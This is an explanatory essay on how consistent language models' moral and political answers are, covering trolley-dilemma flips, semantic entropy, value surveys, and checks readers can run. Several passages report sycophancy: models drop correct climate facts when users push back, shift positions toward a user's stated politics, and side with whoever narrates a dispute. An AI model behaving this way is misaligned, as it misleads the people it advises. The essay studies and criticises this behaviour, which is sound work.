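Averaging doesn't account for all of the apparent stability. Huang also asked the models to rate how acceptable each option was, using 24 combinations of scale and wording, and separately to describe in their own words what they would do. A second model then classified the free answers. The answering model chose one option in 97.5% of them, and two classifying models never assigned opposite choices to the same answer.

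The ratings and the free-text answers largely agreed. If a model rated the sacrifice as more acceptable in one dilemma than in another, it also tended to choose the sacrifice more often there in free text, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. Each request was separate, so a model couldn't see its ratings when it wrote its free-text answers. Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured the sacrifice in some dilemmas where the other models opposed it, and did so consistently across differently worded scales.

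This is the best evidence here for Himmelreich's first reading, that a stable disposition lies behind some of the unstable answers. It suggests that the instruction "Answer only yes or no" creates part of the inconsistency researchers report. But a correlation across dilemmas doesn't guarantee the same verdict every time on any one of them. Huang also never changed the stories themselves, so a disposition that holds across rating scales might still shift when the narrator changes.

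### What has shrunk and what remains

These experiments used different dilemmas, so comparisons between older and newer models are rough. Reversals on an unchanged or lightly reworded question seem rarer in most recent large models than GPT-4o's 25%. It is less clear how much of this is progress, because GPT-4o-mini already gave the same answer to the switch case 99% of the time, and GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts on 96% of the Reddit stories. Pfeffer and colleagues may have happened to test a particularly unstable combination of model and prompt. Luna's repeat answers also show that newer models aren't always more consistent.

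Small open models may still contradict themselves often. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three of them to reason within a single ethical theory and found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs of answers they compared. But their prompts varied the moral tension slightly as well as the style, so some of the differences may have been reasonable responses to different questions.

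Models from 2026 are still sensitive to the answer format and the order of options, although reasoning reduces some of this sensitivity. Their answers also still drift while the model name stays the same, and users can do nothing about it. The large-scale evidence on changing the narrator comes from older models, and neither Madur nor Huang repeated that test. Longer reasoning may not fix the narrator's effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the Reddit stories to four reasoning models, moving the instructions or asking for the explanation first still contributed to an overall flip rate of 19.4%. The models rechecked their conclusions most in the stories where their verdicts were least stable. Training for consistency may not fix it either, since the model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* became steadier when the options changed places but kept siding with whoever told the story.

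Most of the remaining flips occur where a model is close to undecided. Models' answers to Huang's paired questions matched on dilemmas where a model leaned strongly one way and differed where it was near the midpoint. On Reddit, verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with only 9% for verdicts against the other party. A model will probably condemn stealing from a colleague however the question is worded, but the wording may determine its answer on a closer call, such as whether to tell a sister that her husband has lost his job.

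## Whether asking again shows that an answer can be trusted

The simplest way to test a chatbot's answer is to ask the question again. If the model was guessing, the next answer may be different. In 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford published a measure called semantic entropy, which scores how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. It detects many wrong answers, but not the ones a model gives every time. It also cannot show whether a moral verdict is a good one.

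### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, in response to the same prompt.

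Comparing the words of the answers would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore compares meanings:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, at a temperature of 1.
2. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other, given the question. If they do, they go in the same group.
3. The program estimates the probability p(c) of each group c. It can add up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group or, if the provider doesn't reveal them, use the group's share of the ten answers.
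4. It computes the entropy, H = -sum of p(c) log p(c), over all the groups.

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 for ten answers with the same meaning, 0.88 if seven name G12C and three name G12D, and 3.32 if all ten differ in meaning. The maximum depends on the number of answers, and *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives it as 2.32 bits for five.

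Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models, using questions that included trivia, biology, search queries and arithmetic problems. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true.

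The method can group answers incorrectly. One model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted these as different. Advice would be harder to group. "Tell your sister" and "Tell your sister, but give him a week to do it first" might be one recommendation or two, depending on what the reader needs to know.

### The entropy of the trolley answers

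The 1,000 trolley answers that Pfeffer and colleagues collected from each model in each case are already in groups: "yes", "no", no clear answer and refusal. For GPT-4o in the switch case, the shares were 41.5%, 30.7%, 26.1% and 1.7%, so:

H = -(0.415 log 0.415 + 0.307 log 0.307 + 0.261 log 0.261 + 0.017 log 0.017)

H = 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.51 + 0.10 = 1.66 bits

The maximum for four groups is 2 bits. The same calculation for the other answers gives:

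| Case | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1.66 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Bridge | 0.57 bits | 1.79 bits |

The entropy of 0.07 means that o1-mini's answers to this prompt were consistent, but they could still be wrong. The answer was "yes" 99.2% of the time, and the entropy would have been the same if it had been "no" 99.2% of the time, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups of answers.

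Entropy can also fall because a model stops giving verdicts. When Himmelreich repeated the switch prompt on 14 March 2026, GPT-4o gave no verdict 69% of the time. Sorted into "yes", "no" and neither, its answers had an entropy of 1.20 bits, compared with 1.56 for Pfeffer and colleagues' answers. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with using entropy to test factual answers, because a model trained to say "I don't know" can do so with as little entropy as when it states a fact it knows.

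### Errors that survive repetition

Farquhar and colleagues said that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training text. Their tests included such errors, but the method still did well, so they concluded that arbitrary errors made up a large part of models' mistakes at the time.

Later work has focused on the errors that the method misses. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats across samples are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Four kinds of error detection, including some that don't rely on repetition, struggled to catch them.

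Questions that people often get wrong are a hard test for the same reason. On a set of these, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones on average, but the two overlapped too much for the difference to be useful. Programs that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92, but a chatbot's users cannot run them.

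Missing information can have the same effect as a misconception, because a model that lacks a definition may make the same wrong assumption every time it answers. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 456 multiple-choice questions without a definition it needed. Entropy, a measure of how much ten answers to a question varied, scored 0.616 at picking out the errors, about the same as the model's own stated confidence (0.617).

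The training that turns a base model into a chatbot may make errors more repeatable. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions made at least ten times as many errors in which the model gave its words an average probability of 95% or more. When the researchers resampled each of these confident errors ten times, 68.4% came back identical. Semantic entropy, which uses differences in meaning between repeated answers to detect errors, scored 0.78 on the base models but 0.51 on the trained ones, about the same as a coin toss.

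That last comparison is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. The six models in Farquhar and colleagues' main test had also been through instruction training, and the method scored 0.790 on them. Huang and colleagues also report different counts of confident errors for the same model, 1,768 in one table and 924 in another. The direction of their result is believable, but the exact figures need confirming.

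These scores show that the success of semantic entropy depends on why the model is wrong, which a reader who has just received an answer usually doesn't know. They don't show that the method has got worse since 2024, because the later researchers mostly chose questions on which they expected it to fail.

### How much agreement should count

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 70 right. When someone asks the questions again, it repeats 90% of its right answers. Half of its 30 wrong answers are guesses that change, and the other half are systematic errors that stay the same.

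| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | 63 | 15 | 81% |
| Answer changes | 7 | 15 | 32% |

A reader should be 70% confident in an answer before asking again, 81% confident if the answer stays the same, and 32% confident if it changes. A changed answer is the stronger evidence here because it usually means the model was guessing, whereas a repeated answer can come from knowledge or from a systematic error.

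If four fifths of the errors are systematic, the reader learns much less from asking again. Answers that stay the same are then right 72% of the time, hardly more than the 70% the reader started with, and answers that change are right 54% of the time. The value of asking again therefore depends on how many of the model's errors are guesses, which will differ between, say, obscure dates and popular myths.

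This reasoning requires a right answer, and whether to tell a sister that her husband has lost his job may have no answer that everyone could check. If ten replies split five to five, the model has shown no stable view on that prompt. If all ten are "tell her", the model may have a stance, or it may be following something in the prompt, as GPT-4o-mini did when it kept answering "yes" after Himmelreich had changed what "yes" meant. That model's answers would have had very low entropy in both versions.

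A person's consistent answers show that she means what she says, but her reasons may still be bad. The same applies to a model. Once a model has given the same verdict to repeated and reworded questions, asking again adds almost nothing. Readers then have to judge the facts behind the verdict, the interests considered, and whether the reasons would hold in a similar case. They can do this without settling whether the model "really" holds the view.

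### A steadier model that still sided with the narrator

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in October 2026, shows how consistency can improve without better judgment. The researchers took 156 moral dilemmas from classic literature and had a small open model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight arguments about each under an assigned ethical theory. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the kind that won.

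Training made the model's verdicts more consistent when the order of the options changed, but the model still sided with both narrators of the same conflict almost as often as before. Its share of evasive replies to requests for advice also fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, so a user would probably have thought it a more confident and reliable adviser. Yet its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on a set of fables that each had one accepted moral.

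The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to start from the easiest premise available, the one the user supplied. Another of their results fits this explanation. When they put four chosen examples in the model's prompt instead of training it, 2.1% of verdicts flipped, compared with 6.6% after training, and the model sided with both narrators in 26.8% of cases, down from 45.3%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%.

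The experiment used one small model and trained each version only once, so it doesn't show that larger models behave the same way. But it does refute the assumption that a model that passes one consistency test will also pass the others or make better judgments.

### Right answers that models gave up

Repeating a question is also different from objecting to the answer. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report that tested objections, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference. The UN's account of it appears in Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and inventing evidence.

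*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that every model changed some of its answers when the user pushed back, and that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Under enough pressure, some models agreed that carbon dioxide isn't the main cause of global warming. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first disagreement, before the user had claimed any expertise or offered any evidence, so disagreement alone accounted for roughly 25 to 28 points of the fall.

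A fall of 31 to 35 points means that most correct answers stayed correct after repeated prompting. Heath (2026) therefore overstates the result in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* by writing that every model "gave up on providing correct answers". The "eight in ten" is a share of the answers that changed, not of all the answers that users challenged.

A model can pass a consistency test and still give way like this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested user pressure only on questions that a model had answered correctly twice, with the options reordered the second time. Wrong opinions from the user still flipped some of these answers, and in all three models tested, several rounds of wrong opinions flipped more answers than a single round did.

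Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested whether objecting to a model's answers corrects its mistakes, using small open models and short factual questions. Telling a model that it was wrong, without suggesting another answer, made it abandon some correct answers but almost never led it to correct a wrong one. When the user suggested an answer, the models often adopted it, whether or not it was right. If current chatbots behave similarly, "Are you sure?" is a poor test of an answer. On a textbook climate question, where the first answer is usually right, a model that changes its answer after a bare objection has probably replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

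### What readers can check for themselves

A reader can test an answer by asking the question again in a new conversation, using exactly the same words. If he changes the wording, he can't tell whether a different answer came from chance or from the change. He needs a new conversation because the old one already contains the model's first answer, which can influence the next. If the new answers conflict, the first one was not settled, and on a factual question it may well have been a guess.

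A few matching answers prove little. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time, three new conversations will all produce the same answer about 52% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers, more than most people will want to read.

Asking a model the same question even a hundred times would not expose a systematic error. Tran took 81 wrong answers that one model had kept when asked again, and repeating the questions in a fresh conversation corrected none of them. Asking a different company's chatbot may help a little, since its errors won't be identical, but models learn from much of the same text and can share a misconception.

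Someone who has asked as the sibling can test the answer by starting a new conversation and asking as the brother-in-law, with the same facts: "I've lost my job and haven't told my wife. Her brother knows. Should he tell her?" If the model tells the sibling to speak up but tells the husband that the news is his to break, it is siding with whoever asks. If it gives both the same advice, that is better evidence of a stance than ten identical replies to the sibling. Adding a sympathetic detail to only one version would weaken the test, because a new fact can be a good reason for different advice.

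If a question has no narrator, he can change the order of the options or ask about the opposite claim. "Is this policy fair?" and "Is this policy unfair?" should not both get a "yes". Asking the model to reason first may also help. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), a reasoning prompt nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet's tendency to go along with assumptions built into a question, and the model still responded to evidence. The experiment used debate questions, so the result may not carry over to family quarrels.

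**Asking for the opposing case** can reveal a consideration that the first answer left out, such as the husband's plan to tell his wife once he has spoken to a lawyer. It can also show which facts the disagreement depends on, so that the reader can check them. For example, the case for telling the sister may depend on whether she is about to sign a mortgage.

A good opposing case doesn't show that the first answer was wrong, because a model will write one against almost any position on request. It is better to ask for it neutrally ("What is the best argument against this?") than to say that one disagrees, because the model may then change its answer just to agree. Asking for the opposing case works best on contested questions. On a settled one, such as the causes of climate change, it may only produce a fluent argument for something false.

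**Checking the sources** is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on the model's own answers, so it can expose an error that the model repeats every time. Asking the model to list its sources is not enough. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* found that, on questions about citations, entropy is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and it recommends looking the citations up.

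The reader also has to find the claim in the source, not just confirm that the source exists and covers the subject. Tran gave models a retrieved sentence after they had persisted in an error. The models corrected 67% to 76% of the errors when the sentence contained the right answer, and at most 16% when it didn't. In the worst case, sentences without the answer led a model to abandon 70% of its correct answers. A chatbot with a search tool can therefore cite a real, relevant page and still be wrong.

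A reader can use sources to settle part of the question about the sister, such as whether she would be liable for her husband's debts. But neither sources nor a hundred identical replies can settle how much his wish for privacy should count against her need to know.

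## Political and value questionnaires given to language models

Political surveys include questions that no source can settle, such as how far the state should redistribute income. Researchers also put these questions to language models, and in most of their studies the models' answers lean left. This lean is an average over many answers. A chatbot's answer to a single question about one tax may differ from that average or change with how the question is asked.

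### From a survey item to a score

Suppose a survey item reads "The government should spend more on public transport", with five answers from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). The researcher puts the item and the answers in a prompt and tells the model to reply with a number. If another item proposes cutting the transport budget, the researcher reverses its scores, so that a high number always means support for public transport. The researcher then treats the average over all the items as the model's position.

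Some researchers use the number that the model writes. Others read the probability p(a) that the model gives to each answer a, and calculate an expected score:

score = sum of a × p(a)

A model that answers "neutral" (3) with 60% probability and "agree" (4) with 40% probability has an average score of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.4. A model that answers "strongly agree" (5) with 60% probability and "strongly disagree" (1) with 40% probability has the same average, 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 3.4. The shared score hides the fact that the second model gives different users strong, opposite answers, while the first model's answers are always mild.

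Researchers who collect free-text answers need a way to score them. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate each answer on a five-point scale and took the median. On a sample of 200 answers, the median fell on the same political side as the human raters' consensus 80.5% of the time. That is good enough for averages over thousands of answers, but individual ratings contain a fair amount of error.

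### Forced choices and free answers

An influential early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), used about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. It compared the probabilities that models gave to the listed answers with how the public and 60 demographic groups had answered. The models matched the public poorly, and they still matched many groups poorly when the prompt told them to answer as a member of the group.

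This method measures whose answers a model's answers resemble. It can't show whether the model has opinions, since a printed table of Pew's survey results would match the public's answers perfectly without having any opinions.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues questioned the multiple-choice format in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. The test offers no neutral answer, and earlier researchers had often added instructions that forced models to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently when they were not forced to choose, and that their answers also depended on how the prompt forced them. The answers changed again when the models could write freely, as they do for most users.

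The same problem appears when only the length of the answer changes. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In one format, the model chose between two actions. In the other, it wrote a fixed number of arguments, starting with the values it ranked highest. The value rankings inferred from the two formats correlated only weakly. Rankings also differed between answers with five arguments and those with ten or twenty, and were less consistent on Pew's public issues than on everyday dilemmas. Small models' failure to put their arguments in the requested order may explain some of the mismatch.

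Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven more recent open models. Multiple-choice and free-text scores fell on the same political side in 70.6% of matched cases. This is less agreement than it sounds, because if a model gave left-leaning answers 70% of the time in each format, and the formats were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The researchers used free text only for prompts with politically loaded wording, which pushed both answers in the same direction and probably raised the agreement. Errors in rating the free text would have lowered it. The figure excludes the study's three closed-source models.

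### Ideological mimicry

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues were mainly interested in how models respond when users reveal their politics. They call it "ideological mimicry" when a model's stated position shifts towards the one the user's message conveys. They tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and asked each loaded question five times.

The first test changed only the politically loaded terms in each question. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". The table gives the share of question pairs in which changing the term reversed the model's position.

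| Models | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed-source models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Almost all of the 7.3% average comes from GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each changed sides in at most 0.9% of theirs.

Random variation between samples explains little of this, because most models rarely contradicted themselves when the researchers repeated a multiple-choice question. The researchers accept that the paired terms aren't strict synonyms. "Illegal" stresses that somebody broke the law, which a reader might reasonably consider relevant. But people who use either term want to know about the same policy and the same people, and some of them would get opposite answers.

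Another test built an assumption into the question. For example, a question on immigration could begin by mentioning pressure on public services or migrants' contribution to economic growth. Across all ten models and both formats, opposing assumptions moved answers by an average of 1.14 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms.

Models' tendency to agree with whatever a prompt asserts could also explain the multiple-choice part of this result. Suppose a model answers "agree" (4) both to a statement in favour of immigration and to one against it. The researchers reverse the score of the anti-immigration statement, turning its 4 into a 2, and record a two-point shift towards the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice figure measures differences in agreement, not a pure change of policy position. The loaded-terms test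 avoids this problem because both versions ask the same question.

The researchers also put invented user biographies before neutral survey questions, varying the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology affected the answers most in every model they could analyse. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The larger gap is more than a third of the distance between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The other characteristics had small and uneven effects, so models apparently adapted much more to the beliefs users stated than to those someone might guess from their age or race.

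A model can give two users different answers that still fall on the same side of an issue. If a liberal gets an answer scored 3.9 and a conservative gets one scored 3.3, both read mild agreement, and the model may have a fairly steady position that it expresses more or less strongly. The 1.48-point gap is harder to explain this way, because a model that starts anywhere near neutral would end up on different sides for the two users.

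### How the questionnaire affects the lean

A model's political position can also change with the set of questions it is asked. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The models came out left of centre. When asked to vote on actual referendums, they agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals.

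A bias towards existing policies may explain part of this. In October 2026, several outlets reported that chatbots favoured policies already in place, describing *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Wynes, Shah and Milardović, in *Environmental Research Communications*. In one example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

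Wynes and colleagues wrote 24 basic dilemmas of this kind. They gave each one 100 trade-off sizes, from 1% to 100%, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, for a total of 4,800 prompts per chatbot. The six chatbots they tested recommended going ahead with existing plans about 70% of the time and with new ones 34% of the time. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

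Describing a policy as existing changes more than the wording. Repealing a rule takes work, and people may have made plans around it, so a sensible adviser could demand a better reason for changing it than for keeping it. That probably doesn't justify a gap of 36 percentage points, especially as the prompts in the turbine example mentioned neither the work nor people's plans. Either way, a model with this habit will look progressive when a progressive policy is already in force and conservative when someone first proposes it.

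The language of the prompt can also change a model's answers. Barmettler found that the share of answers that stayed the same across languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that, in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. But none of the prompting techniques they tried changed the models' positions on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians, so a model may have firm positions on some issues and hardly any on others.

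A model's answers can also depend on the order of the options and on whether the prompt explains the political scale. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) told models to answer as particular people, using data from 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between policy proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the models' choices. In another test, they told one model which end of the left-right scale was left and which was right, and 20.5% to 28.1% of its choices changed. For Chile, the correlation between the simulated and real left-right differences over the proposals rose from about -0.45 to about +0.40.

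The model may have misread the scale. It was imitating other people, so the error is not evidence about its own politics, but it shows that a missing label can reverse a political result that looks systematic. The clearer scale raised agreement with the real people's choices by only three to four percentage points.

### Stability in a role play

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) provides evidence for a steadier lean. The researchers tested eight models in twenty political role plays, each with four stages. In one, police install cameras to stop muggings, a privacy group asks the model's character to sue, crime falls, and the cameras wrongly flag the character as a suspect. Three judge models scored the replies on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition. The researchers combined the trait scores into one score from -100 (right) to +100 (left).

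Seven models leaned left on average. No model's score moved by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last, although the replies were much firmer under the pressure of the story than in answer to a direct question. Khetan and Khetan interpret this as general stability.

The result is weaker than it looks for two reasons. All four stages took place in one conversation, so the model was continuing a text in which its character had already taken a position. The score is also an average over twenty stories, so a move to the left in one can cancel a move to the right in another. Rewording the scenarios changed the trait scores more in the later stages than in the early ones.

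The zero point is uncertain as well. The judges gave a deliberately balanced text a score of +15.5. If that score is neutral, the left-leaning models, which averaged 25 to 39, are only about 9 to 23 points left of neutral. The paper also gives three different overall scores for Grok (-22.7, -17.8 and -7.8), and the rightward lean is not statistically significant at -7.8.

Khetan and Khetan say that a model "does not hold beliefs or opinions" and only mirrors patterns in human language. Their experiment doesn't test this claim and couldn't easily do so, because they can't separate the model's tendencies from those of the character it plays.

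### A stable core of values?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models have values of their own. In the largest study of this kind, they gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, family and work in many countries. They compared the results with the profiles of about 95,000 human respondents.

The researchers asked each question with 625 different backgrounds, which combined five levels of each of four factors: economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. With 242 questions, this gives 151,250 queries per model, which the paper rounds to 150,000. Its stated total of 31.8 million queries is exactly twice 150,000 for each of the 106 models, perhaps because the researchers tested the models with and without written reasoning.

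To turn answers into values, they used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, which includes power, achievement, benevolence, tradition and security. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each question measured. If a question asks how important friends are, "very important" scores 1, "rather important" 0.66, "not very important" 0.33 and "not at all important" 0. A respondent's score for a value is the average over the questions assigned to it:

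score for value k = (1/n) × sum of the scores on its n questions

The researchers scored each model by weighting the possible answers by their probabilities. This gives a model one profile of ten numbers for each of 625 backgrounds, and together its profiles form a cloud of points.

Zhang and colleagues found that these clouds were compact and close together, mostly outside the range of national populations. All twelve closed-source models in the paper's main table were farther from the human average than people typically are from one another. Most were closest to the "Dynamic Challenger", the rarest of five human types, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about 10.5% of respondents. The researchers conclude that models have an "intrinsic value system", and that their answers "swing" around a stable centre that resists correction.

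Much of the evidence that models' answers to subjective questions vary between runs comes from a task unrelated to values. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict which emoji went with a tweet, and their answers varied across five runs for more than half of the tweets. Their answers to mathematical questions stayed the same. The researchers treat the emoji task as subjective, but it has a right answer, the emoji in the original tweet. A model could be unsure which emoji a stranger used and still have firm views about euthanasia.

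The first evidence for the stable centre comes from the same task. The researchers measured how often a model repeated its most common answer and subtracted how often its answers were correct. If a model answers "heart" four times out of five and the tweet had a smiley, it gets 0.8 for consistency and at most 0.2 for accuracy. The average gap was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. This shows that both models often repeated a wrong guess, which is the systematic error that semantic entropy misses, but not that they were attached to a value.

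The survey results are better evidence, but a stable average can arise without any stable answers. If a model answered every question by coin toss, scoring 0 or 1, its score for a value that depends on 25 questions would average 0.5, with a typical deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1. Averaging over 625 backgrounds would reduce the deviation to 0.1/√625 = 0.004, so the average would be almost perfectly stable even though the model had no leaning on any question.

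Models don't answer at random, because different models settled at different positions. On a scale where the typical distance between people is 0.527, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the human average and Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608. These differences could still come partly from habits such as agreeing or choosing the first option, which Huang found in models' answers to moral dilemmas.

The labels may also be unreliable. All five labelling models assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity, and the researchers treat this unanimity as a sign of high confidence. But in Schwartz's theory, care for the people close to you belongs to benevolence. Poor labels make the scores for the ten values less accurate, even when all five models agree on them.

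Comparing a model's cloud with a country's is also questionable, because a country's spread shows how much its citizens differ from each other, whereas a model's shows how much one system's answers change between backgrounds. A single person who answered the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a nation. It is unclear whether the most advanced models have the tightest clouds, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had much larger spreads than any other model in the table.

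The paper's experiments in changing models' values are evidence against the idea that the centre is hard to correct. The researchers tried to shift ten values in each of two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They counted a shift as effective only if it was comparable to typical differences between national populations. On a second set of questions, prompts alone produced effective shifts in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and value. The exceptions were tradition in both models and security in Llama. In the main experiment, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and nature) changed least between backgrounds.

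Those exceptions suggest that a model can have some tendencies that persist across settings and others that a sentence in the prompt can replace. The evidence fits this better than the stronger claim that a model has an intrinsic value system.

### People are inconsistent too

People's survey answers also depend on wording. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, pollsters asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and 62% said it should not. They asked others whether it should forbid such speeches, and only 46% said it should. Forbidding something means the same as not allowing it, so at least 16% of people would have answered differently with the other wording. The open models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested reversed sides in 16.9% of pairs, averaged over the two formats. The questions were different, but the similar rates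 make it hard to argue that wording effects alone show a speaker has no opinions.

Philip Converse studied Americans whom interviewers had asked the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides from one interview to the next, although national opinion hardly changed. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been better predictors. Converse inferred that a minority held firm views and that the rest answered almost at random. He used the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people give because an interviewer has asked, without having a settled opinion.

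Converse's critics thought he was too hard on the public. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions produced much of the instability in people's answers, and that their underlying attitudes were steadier. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman suggested in 1992 that most people have conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On their account, someone who gives two different answers may be ambivalent rather than without a view.

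A language model's varying answers could likewise reflect non-attitudes, a steady disposition that bad questions obscure, or a mixture of considerations that different prompts bring out. Survey answers alone rarely show which explanation is right, for people or for models. Converse's respondents changed their answers even when the wording stayed the same, whereas recent models mostly repeat their multiple-choice answers unless the wording changes. Asking a model an identical question again would therefore miss many of its non-attitudes.

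Direct comparisons suggest that models are also more sensitive to wording than people in some respects. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares their answers to moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, and they leaned towards "no" even when the question had been reworded so that "yes" was the equivalent answer. People's answers depended somewhat on the wording but didn't show this bias. The study predates the current models, and in Huang's later experiments, written reasoning often reduced the bias but didn't remove it everywhere.

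The objection refutes the argument that models can't have opinions because they are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that a particular inconsistent answer expresses an opinion. If a voter says yes to one wording of a question and no to an equivalent one, a careful pollster doesn't report either answer as the voter's considered view. The same caution is reasonable with a chatbot, and it applies question by question, because a model, like a person, may be more settled on some questions than on others.

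A chatbot's sensitivity to the word "illegal" can also have wider effects than a voter's, because it can change the chatbot's answers to everyone who uses the word, while the voter's affects only one ballot.

### From an average lean to a single answer

A model's average lean can help predict its answer to a new question of the same kind, asked in the same way, but the prediction is less reliable when the model's scores vary widely. In one of the PoliticsBench tables, GPT-5.4-mini averages 29 points left of zero across the twenty stories, with a standard deviation of 8. DeepSeek's model averages 37 points left, with a standard deviation of 25. If the scores follow a bell curve, almost none of the GPT model's stories would fall to the right of zero, compared with about 7% of DeepSeek's. Grok averages 8 points right, with a standard deviation of 31, so about 40% of its stories would fall on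 the left, and knowing that it leans right on average would be little help in predicting its next answer.

Knowing a question's topic usually helps predict a model's answer more than knowing the model's average score. The Claude model in PoliticsBench leaned left overall, but it opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. A reader who expected left-wing answers on those two subjects would have been wrong both times, even though the overall score was accurate.

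The prediction also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose a model scores 3.3 on neutral questions, slightly to the left, and its answers move 0.5 points towards the politics of any user who states them. Its answers will average 3.8 for a liberal who does so and 2.8 for a conservative. The published left lean is correct for users who reveal nothing about themselves, but the answers the conservative sees lean right.

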